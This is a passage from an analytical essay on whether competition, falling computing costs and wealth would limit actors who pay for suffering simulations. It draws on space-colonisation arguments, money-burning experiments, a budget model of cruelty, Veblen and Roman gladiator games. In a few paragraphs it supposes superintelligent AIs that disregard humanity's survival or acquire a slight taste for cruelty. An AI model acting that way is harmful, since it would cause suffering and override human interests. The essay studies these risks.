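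One of the formula's strong assumptions is that a rival reinvests everything, but real people buy houses, hold weddings and give to charity. If a sadist spends 1 per cent of his returns on cruelty and his neighbour spends 1 per cent on a sailing boat, neither gains on the other. Selection works against all consumption, so cruelty is at a disadvantage only if cruel people consume more in total. Competition for status could even reward spending on cruelty, if it impresses people whose favour is useful.

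The formula also assumes that each actor's tastes never change. A sadist's heirs may not share his tastes, and new sadists are born into families that have never spent anything on cruelty. Competition can therefore keep one sadist's fortune small without making new sadists less likely.

One assumption, however, makes the formula understate the effect of waste. It assumes that the smaller actor keeps what it has, but in a war the slightly weaker side may lose everything. Wasting 1 per cent could then be decisive, though only between sides that were otherwise almost equal. Usually luck, timing and the quality of the generals would matter more.

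### Waiting until the race is over

The patient agent Christiano described, who gathers power first and uses it later, gives up even less. Shulman analysed this using two imaginary civilisations that start to colonise an empty universe at the same time. The *Eudaimonians* want to fill star systems with people living rich, happy lives. The *Locusts*, like the agents Carlsmith fears, only want to expand. One might expect the Locusts to win nearly everything, because they never stop to make anyone happy.

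Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would do almost exactly as well, because they can expand at full speed to the farthest galaxies they can reach and only then start using their resources. Until then, they need to carry only a set of instructions.

Both civilisations would send out probes that land, build copies of themselves and launch them towards the next star. Each probe already needs an enormous amount of data for navigation and manufacturing. Shulman estimates that instructions to create happy lives at the end might add one part in a billion. The fuel, shielding and machinery weigh far more than the data, so the probe might lose only a trillionth of its speed. By the time the Locusts had travelled ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, or less than four days' travel at nearly the speed of light. Random events such as meteorite impacts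 would affect their progress much more.

This would not work in an infinite universe, because even a trillionth adds up if the race never ends. The Locusts would eventually get far enough ahead to surround the Eudaimonians and take almost everything beyond them. But the universe is expanding, and galaxies more than a few billion light years away are receding too fast to reach, so selection has limited time to work. Shulman adds that the instructions would probably survive the journey, because probes can compare copies of their data and correct errors, which makes mutation far rarer than in living things.

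Under this argument, cruel values are as protected from competition as kind ones. Suppose a third civilisation sent out probes with instructions to build digital hells at the end. These instructions need not be longer than the Eudaimonians', so they wouldn't slow the probes down any more than theirs would. Nobody could tell from the probes' behaviour along the way what they would build.

Kind competitors may still find it easier than cruel ones to attract supporters. In the discussion under his post, Shulman remarked that launching the first probes would take a huge effort, and that replication alone is not an exciting cause. A promise of good lives would attract more supporters than a promise of digital hells, at least among people like us. However, a ruler who already controlled the launch sites would not need supporters.

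Carlsmith doubts that a good agent can always compete the way its rivals do, because it may refuse to lie, steal or exploit others. An agent without those scruples has more strategies to choose from. A sadist might have few scruples, but so might many agents with no interest in cruelty, and sadism gives no advantage over them.

### Hanson's frontier

The economist Robin Hanson has made the best-known case that competition leaves no room for anyone's values. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) imagines colonists who land at an "oasis" such as a star, use its resources to grow, and launch "seeds" towards other oases. Nobody can enforce property rights over an empty oasis, so whoever arrives first gets it. If colonists want different things and the process continues for long enough, only those who travel at the maximum sustainable speed will remain at the front, and anyone who stops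 to enjoy an oasis will fall behind.

The same pressure would remove colonists who took time to be cruel. In a later chapter, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) writes that the competition would not select "a few idle gods using vast powers to indulge arbitrary whims". Life at the frontier would be as hard as it is for most wild animals, and colonists would spend very little on luxuries. He claims only that his assumptions, taken together, have at least a 5 per cent chance of applying well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants.

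If Hanson is right about the frontier, Shulman's Eudaimonians could have little left to enjoy once the universe is colonized, because everyone, including them, had burned resources to expand faster. Shulman replies that the incentive to burn resources falls as the universe fills up, since nobody gains by expanding faster when there is nowhere left to colonize.

Hanson's comment on Shulman's post narrows the disagreement further. He referred Shulman to a section of the 2008 chapter about colonists who have fallen too far behind to catch up. There he writes that a lineage can remain competitive for a long time even if it sometimes diverts a tiny fraction of its resources at an oasis to colonists who stay put, who could then develop the whole region. Competition at the frontier selects against this habit "though only weakly", so what the settled colonists do with their oases could be "somewhat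 arbitrary". This agrees with the growth formula, in which diverting a tiny share of resources barely slows growth. It also means that selection has little effect on whether the inhabitants are kind or cruel behind the frontier, where most of the colonised universe would eventually be.

The remaining dispute is mostly about how long the race lasts and whether anyone can be patient enough. One commenter on Shulman's post objected that waiting until the end requires a lot of foresight and self-control. Another replied that it is easier to program self-control into a probe than to find a human who has it. *Space races*, a paper on how fast a civilisation could settle the universe, contrasts Hanson's short hops with long-range colonisation. Short hops need many generations of colonists, each of which gives selection another chance to act, whereas a civilisation that launches directly at distant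 targets needs only a few generations.

Carlsmith is less sure than Shulman that patience is enough. He worries that a locust-like agent might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. No agent that wanted to use the galaxy for something, whether happy people, paperclips or hells, would do this. Ordinary rivals could agree to stop such a race, since all of them would lose by it, but locusts would refuse because they want to burn resources. How much this matters depends on whether settled regions can be defended. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at perhaps 80 per cent, though Carlsmith is wary of people who claim to be confident about this.

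### Actors without rivals

This argument assumes that the sadist has rivals. Without them, the sadist still gives up whatever else it could have done with the computing power it uses for cruelty, but nobody overtakes it as a result.

Pager describes a study of American manufacturing plants by Judith Hellerstein, David Neumark and Kenneth Troske, which found that plants with a higher proportion of women were more profitable. This fits Becker's theory, since employers who were willing to hire women could get equally good workers for less. The relationship was particularly strong among plants with market power, where owners could apparently afford to forgo the extra profit. Over five years, however, the plants with more women did not show the pattern of faster growth or changes of ownership that the theory predicts, though five years may be too short to see it. Still, some owners apparently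 kept their position even though prejudice reduced their profits.

A world government would have no outside rivals, so the growth formula, which measures the spender's size against a competitor's, would not apply. A world ruler who spent 10 per cent of the economy's returns on digital hells would slow its growth, but there would be no kinder rival to benefit. Rivals inside the government might object to the waste, but they would need the power to remove the ruler to stop it, and a ruler with reliable control of the army and police could prevent that.

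Hanson considers a strong central government that makes every colonist adopt nearly the same personality for a million years and suppress any deviation. Such a government might be able to keep control even during interstellar expansion. The standard personality, rather than selection, might then determine how colonisation proceeds. Colonisation would be slow if every colonist wanted it to be slow, and the same is true of cruelty.

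The government would have to establish this control early, because the light-speed limit makes colonists with a head start very hard to punish. Hanson wrote in a 1998 mailing-list exchange that the resources needed to catch colonists who get ahead of the colonization wave grow roughly exponentially with the size of their lead.

Cruel actors could also be safe from competition without ruling everyone, if rivals could not profit from attacking their territory. Hanson assumes that even a moderately developed oasis can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need. Long-range weapons might destroy the oasis but could not capture its resources, so a rival would gain little by using them. The first colonists could then keep their oasis indefinitely, however they used it, without needing to grow or be efficient. Anyone who wanted to stop them would have to care enough about their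 victims to accept a loss.

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes a political version of this outcome. Fanatical movements may never win the whole world, and they have serious competitive weaknesses, such as poor judgement and difficulty forming broad coalitions. But the world might stay divided among several powers indefinitely, with fanatics permanently controlling a substantial fraction of the universe. They might use advanced AI to secure their rule. The essay also argues that as technology gives powerful agents more control over the world, outcomes will depend more on what those agents want and less on accident or nature.

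Efforts to protect good values from competition could create an actor of this kind. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require restraining competition a good deal, for example by banning the creation of locust-like agents and limiting military build-up. He calls such controls scary because whoever enforces them needs a great deal of power and may be incompetent or tyrannical. An authority strong enough to stop every locust-like agent and private sadist would also be strong enough to run suffering simulations, and it would have no competitors left to outgrow it.

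## Do people pay to hurt others, and do they do it more when it is cheap?

Competition removes people who enjoy cruelty slowly, if at all, so it matters how many of them there are and how much they would pay to be cruel. Researchers can't let volunteers torment anyone, but they can offer them the chance to pay to do a stranger some small harm, and count how many accept.

*Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* (Buckels, Jones and Paulhus, 2013) describes an experiment in which some students had to do a boring task before they could blast an opponent with noise. The 71 psychology students played a reaction game against an opponent who was supposedly in another room but did not exist. In each round both players chose how loud a burst of noise the loser would hear. The opponent always chose silence, so the students had nothing to avenge. Thirty-two of them could use the noise freely whenever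 they won. The other 39 had to count how often a certain letter appeared in a few paragraphs of nonsense text, once beforehand and again each time they wanted to use the noise.

The students also filled in personality questionnaires. The table shows how strongly each trait correlated with the use of noise, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The first column of figures measures this use by how loud and long the noise was, and the second by how often a student did the work.

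| Trait | Noise was free | Noise required tedious work |
|---|---|---|
| Sadism | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Psychopathy | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| Narcissism | 0.39 | −0.04 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.12 | 0.04 |

When using the noise took no work, sadistic, callous and self-important students all used it more. When it took work, sadism was the only one of these traits that clearly predicted who would do the work. Requiring a little work may therefore deter people who merely don't care about the pain of others, but not people who enjoy it. The evidence for this is thin. With 39 students, the gap between 0.40 and 0.22 could easily be chance, and once the researchers controlled for the other traits, the link between sadism and working to hurt someone was not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.08).

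Buckels and colleagues also offered 71 students a choice of four unpleasant jobs. About 27 per cent chose to kill live bugs in a grinder, not knowing that it left the bugs unharmed, and another 27 per cent chose to help with the killing. The rest chose to clean toilets or endure ice water. Students with high sadism scores were more likely to choose the killing, and those who did it reported more pleasure than those who had picked another job. The researchers left out a neutral job because they expected most people to take it. Many students therefore preferred killing bugs to other unpleasant jobs, but few would probably have given up something pleasant to do it.

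### Paying to destroy other people's winnings

Researchers can vary a price more finely than they can vary boredom. Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, put 116 people, mostly students, into groups of four and let them win money by betting. Two members of each group, chosen arbitrarily by the alphabetical order of their surnames, also received extra money. They then had about £11 on average, and the other two had about £6. Each person could then pay, anonymously and only once, to destroy the others' money. Destroying £1 cost between 2p and 25p, depending on the group, and nobody could keep what they destroyed.

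Nearly two-thirds of the players paid to burn other players' money, and the average player lost almost half of their money. The share of people who burned anything was unrelated to the price, though Zizzo and Oswald had expected a price of 25p to more or less stop the burning. The average amount burned hardly changed between 2p and 10p, and was 44 per cent lower at 25p. The amount people burned did not depend on how much they had won themselves.

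Envy or a sense of unfairness seems to have driven most of this, rather than a wish to see anyone suffer. People mostly burned the richest players' money, and those who had received no gifts burned gift money more than money won by betting. Players who had received gifts often burned others' money out of fear. One of them, who wrote afterwards "So I fried them first", had expected the others to attack.

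Fear makes the effect of price hard to measure, because someone who expects to lose everything anyway has little reason to care what burning costs. In *Fear the evil eye*, a working paper on a similar game, the computer carried out only one randomly chosen player's decisions. Almost half the players still chose to burn, and they eliminated about 23 per cent of the others' earnings.

The *price elasticity* of burning is the percentage by which people cut back when the price rises by 1 per cent. In that game it was below one up to a price of about 22p in the pound, so within that range a higher price meant people did less harm but spent more on it in total.

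### How much of this is spite?

In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh (2008) designed a game that gave players no reason for envy, since both partners could expect to earn the same. Forty students at Tilburg University rated magazine advertisements for pay. After each round they could destroy up to 80 cents of a partner's earnings, which neither cost nor earned them anything.

When the partner could see what had happened, students destroyed money in 8.5 per cent of their decisions. In a second version, random losses hid the students' part in the damage, and the figure rose to 39.4 per cent. Abbink and Sadrieh concluded that people enjoy being nasty and hold back mainly because they fear retaliation.

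Hiding also had an effect when destruction cost money. In a game played only once, *The Moral Costs of Nastiness* (Abbink and Herrmann, 2009) let people pay one unit of money to destroy five. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026), a review of such experiments, reports that 25.8 per cent did so when chance could have caused the loss, and 10 per cent when it could not. If these results are right, secrecy may encourage cruelty at least as much as a low price does, and a simulation on a private computer would be very well hidden.

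A larger experiment casts doubt on both the effect of secrecy and the pleasure. Staněk, Krčál and Čellárová (2025), in *Money burning is driven by reciprocity rather than spite*, gave 300 Czech and Slovak students several chances to burn half of a partner's money for free, which a spiteful person would do every time. In one part, the students chose without knowing what the partner would do. In another, they said whether they would burn if the partner did and if the partner didn't. In a third, they faced a richer partner who could do nothing to them.

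Only five students, or 1.7 per cent, did so. About 45 per cent never burned, and another 45 per cent would burn only in return for being burned. A further 6 per cent burned to even out the money. Secrecy made no clear difference, although the experiment had a 93 per cent chance of detecting an effect as big as Abbink and Herrmann's.

A simpler way to remove fear is to let only one of the two players destroy anything. Jeon and Mago describe four such experiments, in which 0, 4, 11 and 15.5 per cent of people destroyed the other player's money. In the two experiments with the lowest figures, the researchers also tried a version in which both players could attack and whoever attacked first was safe. The rates in that version were 78 per cent and about half. Most people who attack in these games apparently do so out of fear, but up to about one in seven will destroy a harmless stranger's money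 for no gain, at least when the sum is trivial.

*Nastiness in Groups*, by Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues, found that people are also more willing to harm others at their own expense when they decide as a group. The experiments had more than 10,000 participants, and Jeon and Mago report that the rate of destruction rose from about 4 per cent for individuals to 13 per cent for groups. The main reason seems to be that nobody can trace a group's decision to one person. When group members had to justify themselves to each other, the destruction fell sharply. The staff of a company or a ministry might therefore be less reluctant to run a cruel simulation than any of them would be alone.

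### Does a lower price produce more harm?

The largest comparison of these experiments, *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025), combined 95 studies with 24,086 participants. On average, people destroyed money in about 30 per cent of the cases where they could, and destroyed about 20 per cent of the maximum possible amount. The rate depended heavily on the game. The supplement, *Experimental Insights on Anti-Social Behavior*, gives 33 per cent for games like Abbink and Sadrieh's, 22 per cent for games like Zizzo and Oswald's, and 14 per cent for cooperation games in which players can punish each other and retaliate.

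Across all 95 studies, Karakostas and colleagues found no effect of cost. But in the 51 studies of the first two kinds of game, people destroyed money less often when they had to pay to do so. This compares free destruction with destruction at any price, whereas Zizzo and Oswald compared different prices. Both results could be true if going from free to a few pence matters more than adding a few more pence. Staněk and colleagues made burning free partly because people's choices in a small pilot varied more when burning was free than when it cost a fifth of the amount burned.

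Punishment may respond to price more strongly than envy does. Anderson and Putterman (2003), in *Do Non-strategic Sanctions Obey the Law of Demand?*, asked whether the impulse to punish behaves like demand for ordinary goods. Group members chose how much to contribute to a common project, then could pay to reduce each other's earnings at a price that the researchers varied at random. People spent more on punishment when each unit of money did more damage. If the price halves, the same spending buys twice the harm, so higher spending buys more than twice as much, which means the elasticity is above one.

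If the price of a mind-year fell a hundredfold, from $22,000 to $220, and the elasticity *e* stayed constant, the amount of harm would grow by a factor of 100^*e*, so the increase depends heavily on *e*. Zizzo and Oswald calculated an elasticity of 0.46 at a price of 10p, which would give about 8 times as much harm for a twelfth of the original spending. At 25p they calculated 1.15, which would give 200 times as much harm for twice the original spending.

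No experiment covers close to a hundredfold range of prices. Money-burning games also limit the harm a player can do, because he can destroy only the money that the other players have. Someone who wants to bring a rich player down to his own level also has no reason to go further. This may be part of why people in Zizzo and Oswald's experiment burned no more at a price of 2p than at 10p. Simulations have no such limit, since a sadist with cheap computing power could always start another one.

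Some people who punish want others to bear the cost. The economist Jeffrey Carpenter found some evidence that each member punishes less in groups of ten than in smaller groups, apparently because someone else might do it, though having more possible punishers largely made up for this. A retributivist who is content to know that sinners suffer might likewise let whoever runs the digital hell pay for it, and then the price would deter only the operator.

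People sometimes punish even when the target will not notice. Fudenberg and Pathak (2010), in *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation*, found that punishment can sustain cooperation even when people do not observe it. This matters for simulated revenge because the real enemy might never learn that a copy was suffering.

### Hardship and hostility

Jeon and Mago describe a field experiment in southern Namibia in which Sebastian Prediger, Björn Vollan and Benedikt Herrmann let herders pay to destroy part of another herder's money. Among herders from areas with poor grazing land, 40 per cent did so, compared with 23 per cent of those from areas with good grazing land but similar politics and culture. The deterrence argument assumes the opposite pattern, that people with little to spare will waste less of it on cruelty.

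Fear explains some of the difference, but the gap remained among herders who did not expect their partner to attack. Of these, 22 per cent destroyed money in the poor areas, compared with 7 per cent in the better areas. A study of Syrian refugees also found more destruction in camp districts with fewer facilities.

Nobody assigned the herders to their land at random, so something else about the poorer areas could explain the result. The price of destruction did not differ between the areas, so the results suggest that long hardship can strengthen the wish to harm, not that people ignore the price. If so, scarcity would make cruelty both harder to afford and more attractive. This may not apply to a company that is short of chips, because its situation is very different from living on bad grazing land.

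Competition may have a similar effect. Jeon and Mago describe experiments in which a prior contest made players more destructive. They also describe a field study that found more destruction in places with better access to markets, particularly where religious norms and community punishment were weak. So competition might slowly take resources away from cruel actors while making other people crueller.

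### Small sums and mild harms

The victims in these games lose very little. Staněk's students could burn 30 Czech crowns, a little over one euro, and Abbink and Sadrieh's could destroy at most 80 cents a round. David Masclet and Thérèse Rebière compared real money with imaginary money, which is one way to check whether low stakes distort the results. Jeon and Mago report that people destroyed slightly less when the money was real but responded to price in much the same way. That is mildly reassuring about small sums, but it doesn't show what people would do if hurting someone cost them $22,000.

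Some participants may destroy money because the experiment seems to invite it, or because they have nothing else to do. For this reason, Abbink and Sadrieh hid their real question inside a long task of rating advertisements. In another experiment, destruction fell significantly when people had a second activity. Being watched by the researchers has a less consistent effect. In a study of 480 people in rural Namibia, 15.8 per cent destroyed money when they had to tell the experimenter in person, 29.8 per cent when they were anonymous to the other participants but not to the experimenter, and 19.4 per cent when they were anonymous to both.

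Laboratory experiments do not seem to exaggerate nastiness in general. Karakostas and colleagues found more destruction in field experiments than in laboratory ones, and no sign that journals favour studies with high rates of destruction.

The larger difficulty is that most people who would burn a stranger's euro would presumably be horrified by causing severe suffering, so the rates in these games probably overstate how many would pay for a suffering simulation. On the other hand, a few hundred students are unlikely to include the cruellest person in a country, who may be the one that matters. Some users might also tell themselves that a simulated victim feels nothing, which would remove the guilt that stops people from hurting a human being.

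### Do people want bad things for their own sake?

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that people often pursue good things for their own sake, but rarely bad ones. If he is right, few people will want to buy suffering, however low the price, and the cost of computing only has to deter those few.

The experiment by Staněk and colleagues supports the second half of this claim. Burning was free, yet only five people in 300 burned regardless of what their partner did. The experiment supports the first half less strongly, because the 45 per cent who never burned did not have to give anything up. The one-sided games support MacAskill less, with rates of up to 15.5 per cent, although taking a little money from someone once is very different from pursuing harm as a goal in life.

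The same person can also both hurt and help others. Jeon and Mago note that 16 per cent of the Namibian herders who destroyed money also made above-average contributions to a common fund. Some people may like to have an effect on others, whether good or bad. If so, we can't count kind and cruel people separately and compare the totals.

A more serious problem with using the asymmetry as a reason for hope is that, in most of these experiments, the people who did harm would not have described it as bad. They were evening out an unfair gift or retaliating for an attack. During the pandemic, researchers in Japan found people willing to pay to reduce donations to shops that had stayed open despite a government request to close. These participants wanted to punish what they saw as wrongdoing, and the extra destruction disappeared when they learned that a shop was taking safety precautions or risked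 bankruptcy.

MacAskill's claim can therefore be true even if many people want others to suffer. A believer who wants sinners punished forever because he thinks they deserve it counts as a sadist under the wide definition of sadism. But he is pursuing what he believes is a good thing for its own sake, and MacAskill considers that kind of motive common.

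## Do richer actors spend more on cruelty?

The players in money-burning games had only a few pounds each, and in Zizzo and Oswald's experiment those who had won more money did not burn more than the others. This is a poor guide to how someone with a billion dollars and a data centre would behave, since they could easily afford $22,000 for a mind-year. How much more cruelty such a person would buy depends on how the desire for it grows with wealth.

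### A budget for cruelty

Suppose an actor has *R* dollars to divide between its own consumption and suffering simulations, which cost *p* dollars per mind-year. It can afford at most *R* ÷ *p* mind-years, but how many it buys depends on its tastes.

Some people spend a roughly constant share of their money on a pleasure, however rich they are. If that share is *s*, the actor buys *s* × *R* ÷ *p* mind-years. If the actor becomes a thousand times richer and the price falls a thousandfold, the actor buys a million times as much. For example, 0.01 per cent of a $10 million fortune is $1,000, which pays for about 17 days of one mind at $22,000 per mind-year. The same share of $10 billion is $1 million, which pays for about 45,000 years of one mind at $22 per mind-year.

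Other desires are quickly satisfied. Someone who wants to torment a copy of one enemy for one year needs only one mind-year. If a mind-year costs $22,000, they would spend 0.22 per cent of a $10 million fortune. With a $10 billion fortune and a price of $22, they would spend about two billionths of it and still torment only one victim.

A weak taste that is never sated behaves quite differently. Suppose the actor's satisfaction is

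*ln(c) + b × q*

where *c* is what it spends on itself, *q* is the number of mind-years it buys and *b* is a small constant. The logarithm means that every doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction, so an extra dollar matters less to the rich than to the poor. An extra mind-year always adds *b*, however many the actor has already bought.

An extra dollar of consumption adds 1/*c* to the actor's satisfaction. An extra dollar spent on cruelty buys 1/*p* of a mind-year, which adds *b*/*p*. An actor who has bought no cruelty spends the whole fortune on consumption, so *c* equals *R*. Cruelty is then worth buying only if *b*/*p* is larger than 1/*R*, which means the price *p* must be below *bR*. Below that price, the actor spends *p*/*b* on its own consumption and the rest on cruelty.

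If *b* = 10^−9, a very weak taste, a mind-year pleases the actor about as much as a rise of one billionth in its own consumption. An actor with $100,000 buys cruelty only if a mind-year costs less than $0.0001, while an actor with a trillion dollars starts buying when the price falls to $1,000.

The table shows how many mind-years each kind of actor would buy at $220, a hundredth of the earlier estimate.

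| Fortune | Spends a constant 0.01% | Wants one mind-year | Weak taste that is never sated |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| $1 billion | 455 | 1 | 0 |
| $1 trillion | 455,000 | 1 | 3.5 billion |

In the last column, the actor with a trillion dollars keeps $220 billion for itself and spends $780 billion on cruelty. It is no more sadistic than the actor with $100,000, but it has run out of things to buy for itself that it would enjoy more than cruelty.

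At $22,000 per mind-year, an actor with this taste would buy nothing until it had more than $22 trillion, which no private person has. At $220, the threshold would be $220 billion. On idle chips, with the lowest estimate of the computing a mind needs, a mind-year costs $9 in electricity, and the threshold would be $9 billion. Opportunity cost therefore deters actors with weak motives only while computing is expensive relative to their wealth.

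The extreme result depends on the assumption that the billionth victim pleases the actor as much as the first. If each additional victim pleases the actor less, so that *b* × ln(1 + *q*) replaces *b* × *q*, the actor still starts buying at the same price. But with a trillion dollars and a price of $220, it buys about 3.5 mind-years instead of 3.5 billion. So two actors who would pay the same for a first victim can differ a billionfold in the harm they do.

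Nobody knows which formula fits real sadists. Hatred of a particular person probably fades once that person has suffered enough, but a wish for all wrongdoers to suffer may persist because there are always more wrongdoers.

### What the rich will not buy

In a 2024 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, argued that great wealth does not make anyone spend even a little on something they do not value. He was discussing whether humanity would survive superintelligences, AIs far more capable than people. Some enthusiasts for rapid AI development claim that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large.

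Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that builds a shell around the Sun to capture all its light. Leaving a hole big enough to keep Earth in sunlight would mean giving up about 4.5 × 10^−10 of that light. He compares this with asking Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire with $170 billion, for $77. Arnault won't send a stranger $77 merely because he can afford it. He might spend $77 on an expensive cookie, but Yudkowsky argues that this depends almost entirely on whether he wants one.

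Giving money away at random would not help much either. Arnault would run out of money after fewer than three billion gifts of $77, and far more than three billion things cost $77.

The same reasoning is reassuring about an AI that is indifferent to suffering. In the budget model, such an AI has *b* = 0, so the price at which it starts buying cruelty is zero, however wealthy it is. It might still cause suffering as a by-product, but it would not spend resources to cause it. Even if it wasted resources on random projects, very few would be digital hells.

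The argument does not apply to an actor with a small taste for cruelty. An actor with *b* = 10^−9 would give up about a billionth of its consumption for one mind-year, roughly twice the share that the hole in the shell would cost. At $170 billion, that comes to $170. Wealth matters here because it lets the actor satisfy a preference that was too weak to act on before, without noticing the expense.

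One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay similarly distinguished caring a little from caring enough. An AI might be willing to pay $1 to keep a human alive, but that won't help if the human needs an expensive artificial habitat to survive. An actor with only a weak desire for cruelty likewise won't pay for an expensive simulation. But a sadist can look for the cheapest mind that will satisfy him, whereas a human who needs rescuing may be expensive to save.

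Another commenter wanted Yudkowsky to answer Paul Christiano's argument that superintelligences might care about humans a little. A third said Christiano relies on the observation that humans are kind. If AIs could pick up a trace of kindness from humans, they could perhaps pick up a trace of vindictiveness too. This is speculative, but anyone who hopes a very rich AI will be slightly kind also has some reason to worry that it might be slightly cruel.

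A weak taste for cruelty would also be very hard to detect in advance, because most people have never had the chance to buy suffering at a price that would reveal it. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about a friend who seems to have no wish to rule the universe, noting that "nobody has actually offered him the universe". A person with $100,000 and *b* = 10^−9 behaves exactly like someone with no taste for cruelty unless a mind-year costs less than a hundredth of a cent.

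Charitable giving by the rich is a rough guide to which demand pattern is realistic. A commenter estimated that Arnault had given about $100 million to charity, or around 0.1 per cent of his wealth. If he had a weak but insatiable wish to help people, then under the model he would give either nothing or almost everything above some level of wealth. A small, stable share fits his giving better. One man's donations are thin evidence, though, and his fortune may be below that level. An actor with the resources of a star system might be well above it.

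### A very small share of the Sun

Even a small share of a large energy supply could power many suffering minds. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts. Less than half a billionth of that reaches Earth, but this is still about 1.7 × 10^17 watts. If a mind needs 10^15 operations per second and uses 1 kilowatt, this sunlight could power 170 trillion suffering minds at once, or about 20,000 for every person now alive. If a mind needs a hundred times as many operations, the same sunlight could still power about 200 for every person.

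The owner of the shell would hardly notice the lost income, and a rival who avoided the cruelty would gain almost no advantage, but the cruelty would still be an s-risk.

### When the expense is the point

In the cases so far, actors would prefer to avoid the price. But a high price can attract actors to *symbolic cruelty*, which they value for what it displays, such as power, status or loyalty.

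The economist Thorstein Veblen, in *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), called spending of this kind *conspicuous consumption*. Strangers cannot see how rich someone is, but they can see him spend money on things he does not need. Buying bread does not show wealth, because everyone has to eat. Veblen therefore wrote of any expense meant to improve a person's reputation, "In order to be reputable it must be wasteful." He applied this rule to spending "of goods or of services or human life".

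If he is right, the argument that cruelty wastes computing power fails for people who want to show off. A ruler might run a digital hell on machines that could have earned a billion dollars because giving up that much money would impress his generals.

Several of Veblen's examples require an audience. The host of a costly feast or ball invites his competitors, who help him consume more than he could alone and also witness the consumption. Even harmful habits can show rank. Veblen writes that where drink was expensive, drunkenness became honourable because it showed that a man could afford to drink. In patriarchal societies, women had to abstain, except where drink was very cheap.

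In that exceptional case, falling computing prices could either multiply the victims of symbolic cruelty or end the fashion for it. If anyone can buy a mind-year for the price of a coffee, tormenting one simulated mind shows neither wealth nor power. A ruler who wants to be seen spending $1 million must then buy a thousand times as many mind-years whenever the price falls a thousandfold. Or he may lose interest and switch to something still expensive.

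Veblen also thinks that people have an *instinct of workmanship*, which makes them value useful effort and dislike obvious futility. Wasteful spending therefore needs at least a plausible purpose. A society with this instinct might reject a ruler who used computing power to torment simulated people and admitted that it was only for show, so he would have reason to call it justice or religious duty.

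Rich people can also show off their wealth without cruelty. According to Veblen, the same motive leads American millionaires to found colleges, hospitals and museums. What they choose to fund depends on what their audience admires.

### Who paid for the Roman games

Roman audiences admired gladiators. *The Roman Games* (Futrell, 2006), a collection of ancient sources, traces how fights at private funerals became a political tool. At the earliest known show, in 264 BCE, a son honoured his dead father. By the last century of the Republic, politicians used the funeral as a pretext and put on fights years after a relative's death, when it suited their careers.

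The state contributed to the regular festivals, and officials called aediles paid the rest. Gladiator fights were private, so the sponsor paid for everything. In the second century BCE, the historian Polybius put the cost of a lavish show at 30 talents or more. Julius Caesar reportedly owed 1,300 talents before he held any public office, enough for over 40 such shows at Polybius' price. As aedile in 65 BCE, he presented 320 pairs of gladiators.

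Plutarch, who tells the story, thought that Caesar was "buying the greatest place in the world at inconsiderable expense", though people at the time believed he was paying a fortune for a moment's fame.

Other careers suggest that voters punished politicians who did not pay for games. Cicero writes that Mamercus refused to become aedile because of the expense and later lost an election for consul, the highest regular office. Murena suffered in one campaign because he had never given games. He then put on lavish ones, which Cicero said helped him enormously in his next campaign. Cicero said this while defending Murena in court, but the argument would have been useless if the jury had thought that games made no difference.

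Spending on this scale took a substantial share of the sponsor's wealth. Cicero claims his ally Milo spent three inheritances. In the provinces, priests of the imperial cult had to put on shows as part of their office. Streinu (2023), in *The Cost of Gladiatorial Events in the Black Sea*, estimates that a two-day show with gladiators and animals in that region cost 60,000 to 100,000 sesterces. He assumes every sponsor had a fortune of at least 400,000 sesterces, the legal minimum. A sponsor with only that much would have spent 15 to 25 per cent of it on the show.

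Rome's recorded gladiator shows became larger as its leading families grew much richer. Futrell's sources mention 44 gladiators at a funeral in 216 BCE, 120 in 183, and 640 at Caesar's show. The increase was uneven, since Livy describes a show of 74 men in 174 as big for its day. War enriched the leading families, but it also made high office more valuable, and the competition for it intensified. Politicians therefore had both more money for shows and more reason to pay for them, and the record does not show how much each contributed.

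### A cap on the price of gladiators

A decree of the Roman senate from about 177 CE suggests that rivalry between sponsors raised the price of gladiators. It ranked gladiators and capped the price a sponsor could pay for each rank, depending on the show's budget. According to Streinu, the best fighters could cost up to 5,000 sesterces in a show with a budget of 30,000 to 60,000, and up to 15,000 in the most expensive shows. He blames the high prices that the decree was meant to control on the ambition of sponsors, who bid for the same fighters as they tried to outdo each other.

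Suppose two priests in neighbouring cities each plan to spend 60,000 sesterces on gladiators. One raises his budget to 80,000 to outdo the other, who then does the same. Each now spends 20,000 sesterces more than he planned, and neither has gained prestige over the other. Neither can cut back alone without losing prestige, but both would welcome a law that limited their spending. People who simply enjoyed spending money on gladiators would have had less reason to want such a law.

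Carter (2003), in *Gladiatorial Ranking and the "SC de Pretiis Gladiatorum Minuendis"*, also reads the decree as an attempt to reduce the cost of the shows. *Lex Gladiatoria*, the Conjunto Arqueológico de Itálica's description of the bronze tablet found at the site, instead attributes the high prices to abuses by those who controlled the gladiators. Both explanations may be partly right, because a dealer can overcharge most easily when his customers are afraid of looking cheap.

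The decree also abolished a tax of 25 to 33 per cent on the shows. The text that Streinu quotes explains that the emperors' money should not be stained with human blood. The emperors may have been sincere, but abolishing the tax made the fights cheaper to put on.

### Many victims or a few visible ones

The growth from 22 pairs of gladiators to 320 suggests that display needs many victims, which matters a great deal to anyone who wants to limit suffering. Numbers are easy to compare, so a sponsor could outdo a rival by presenting more fighters. King Antiochus IV of Syria did something like this in 166 BCE. He wanted to surpass the games that the Roman general Aemilius Paullus had held in Macedonia, so his opening procession included 240 pairs of gladiators.

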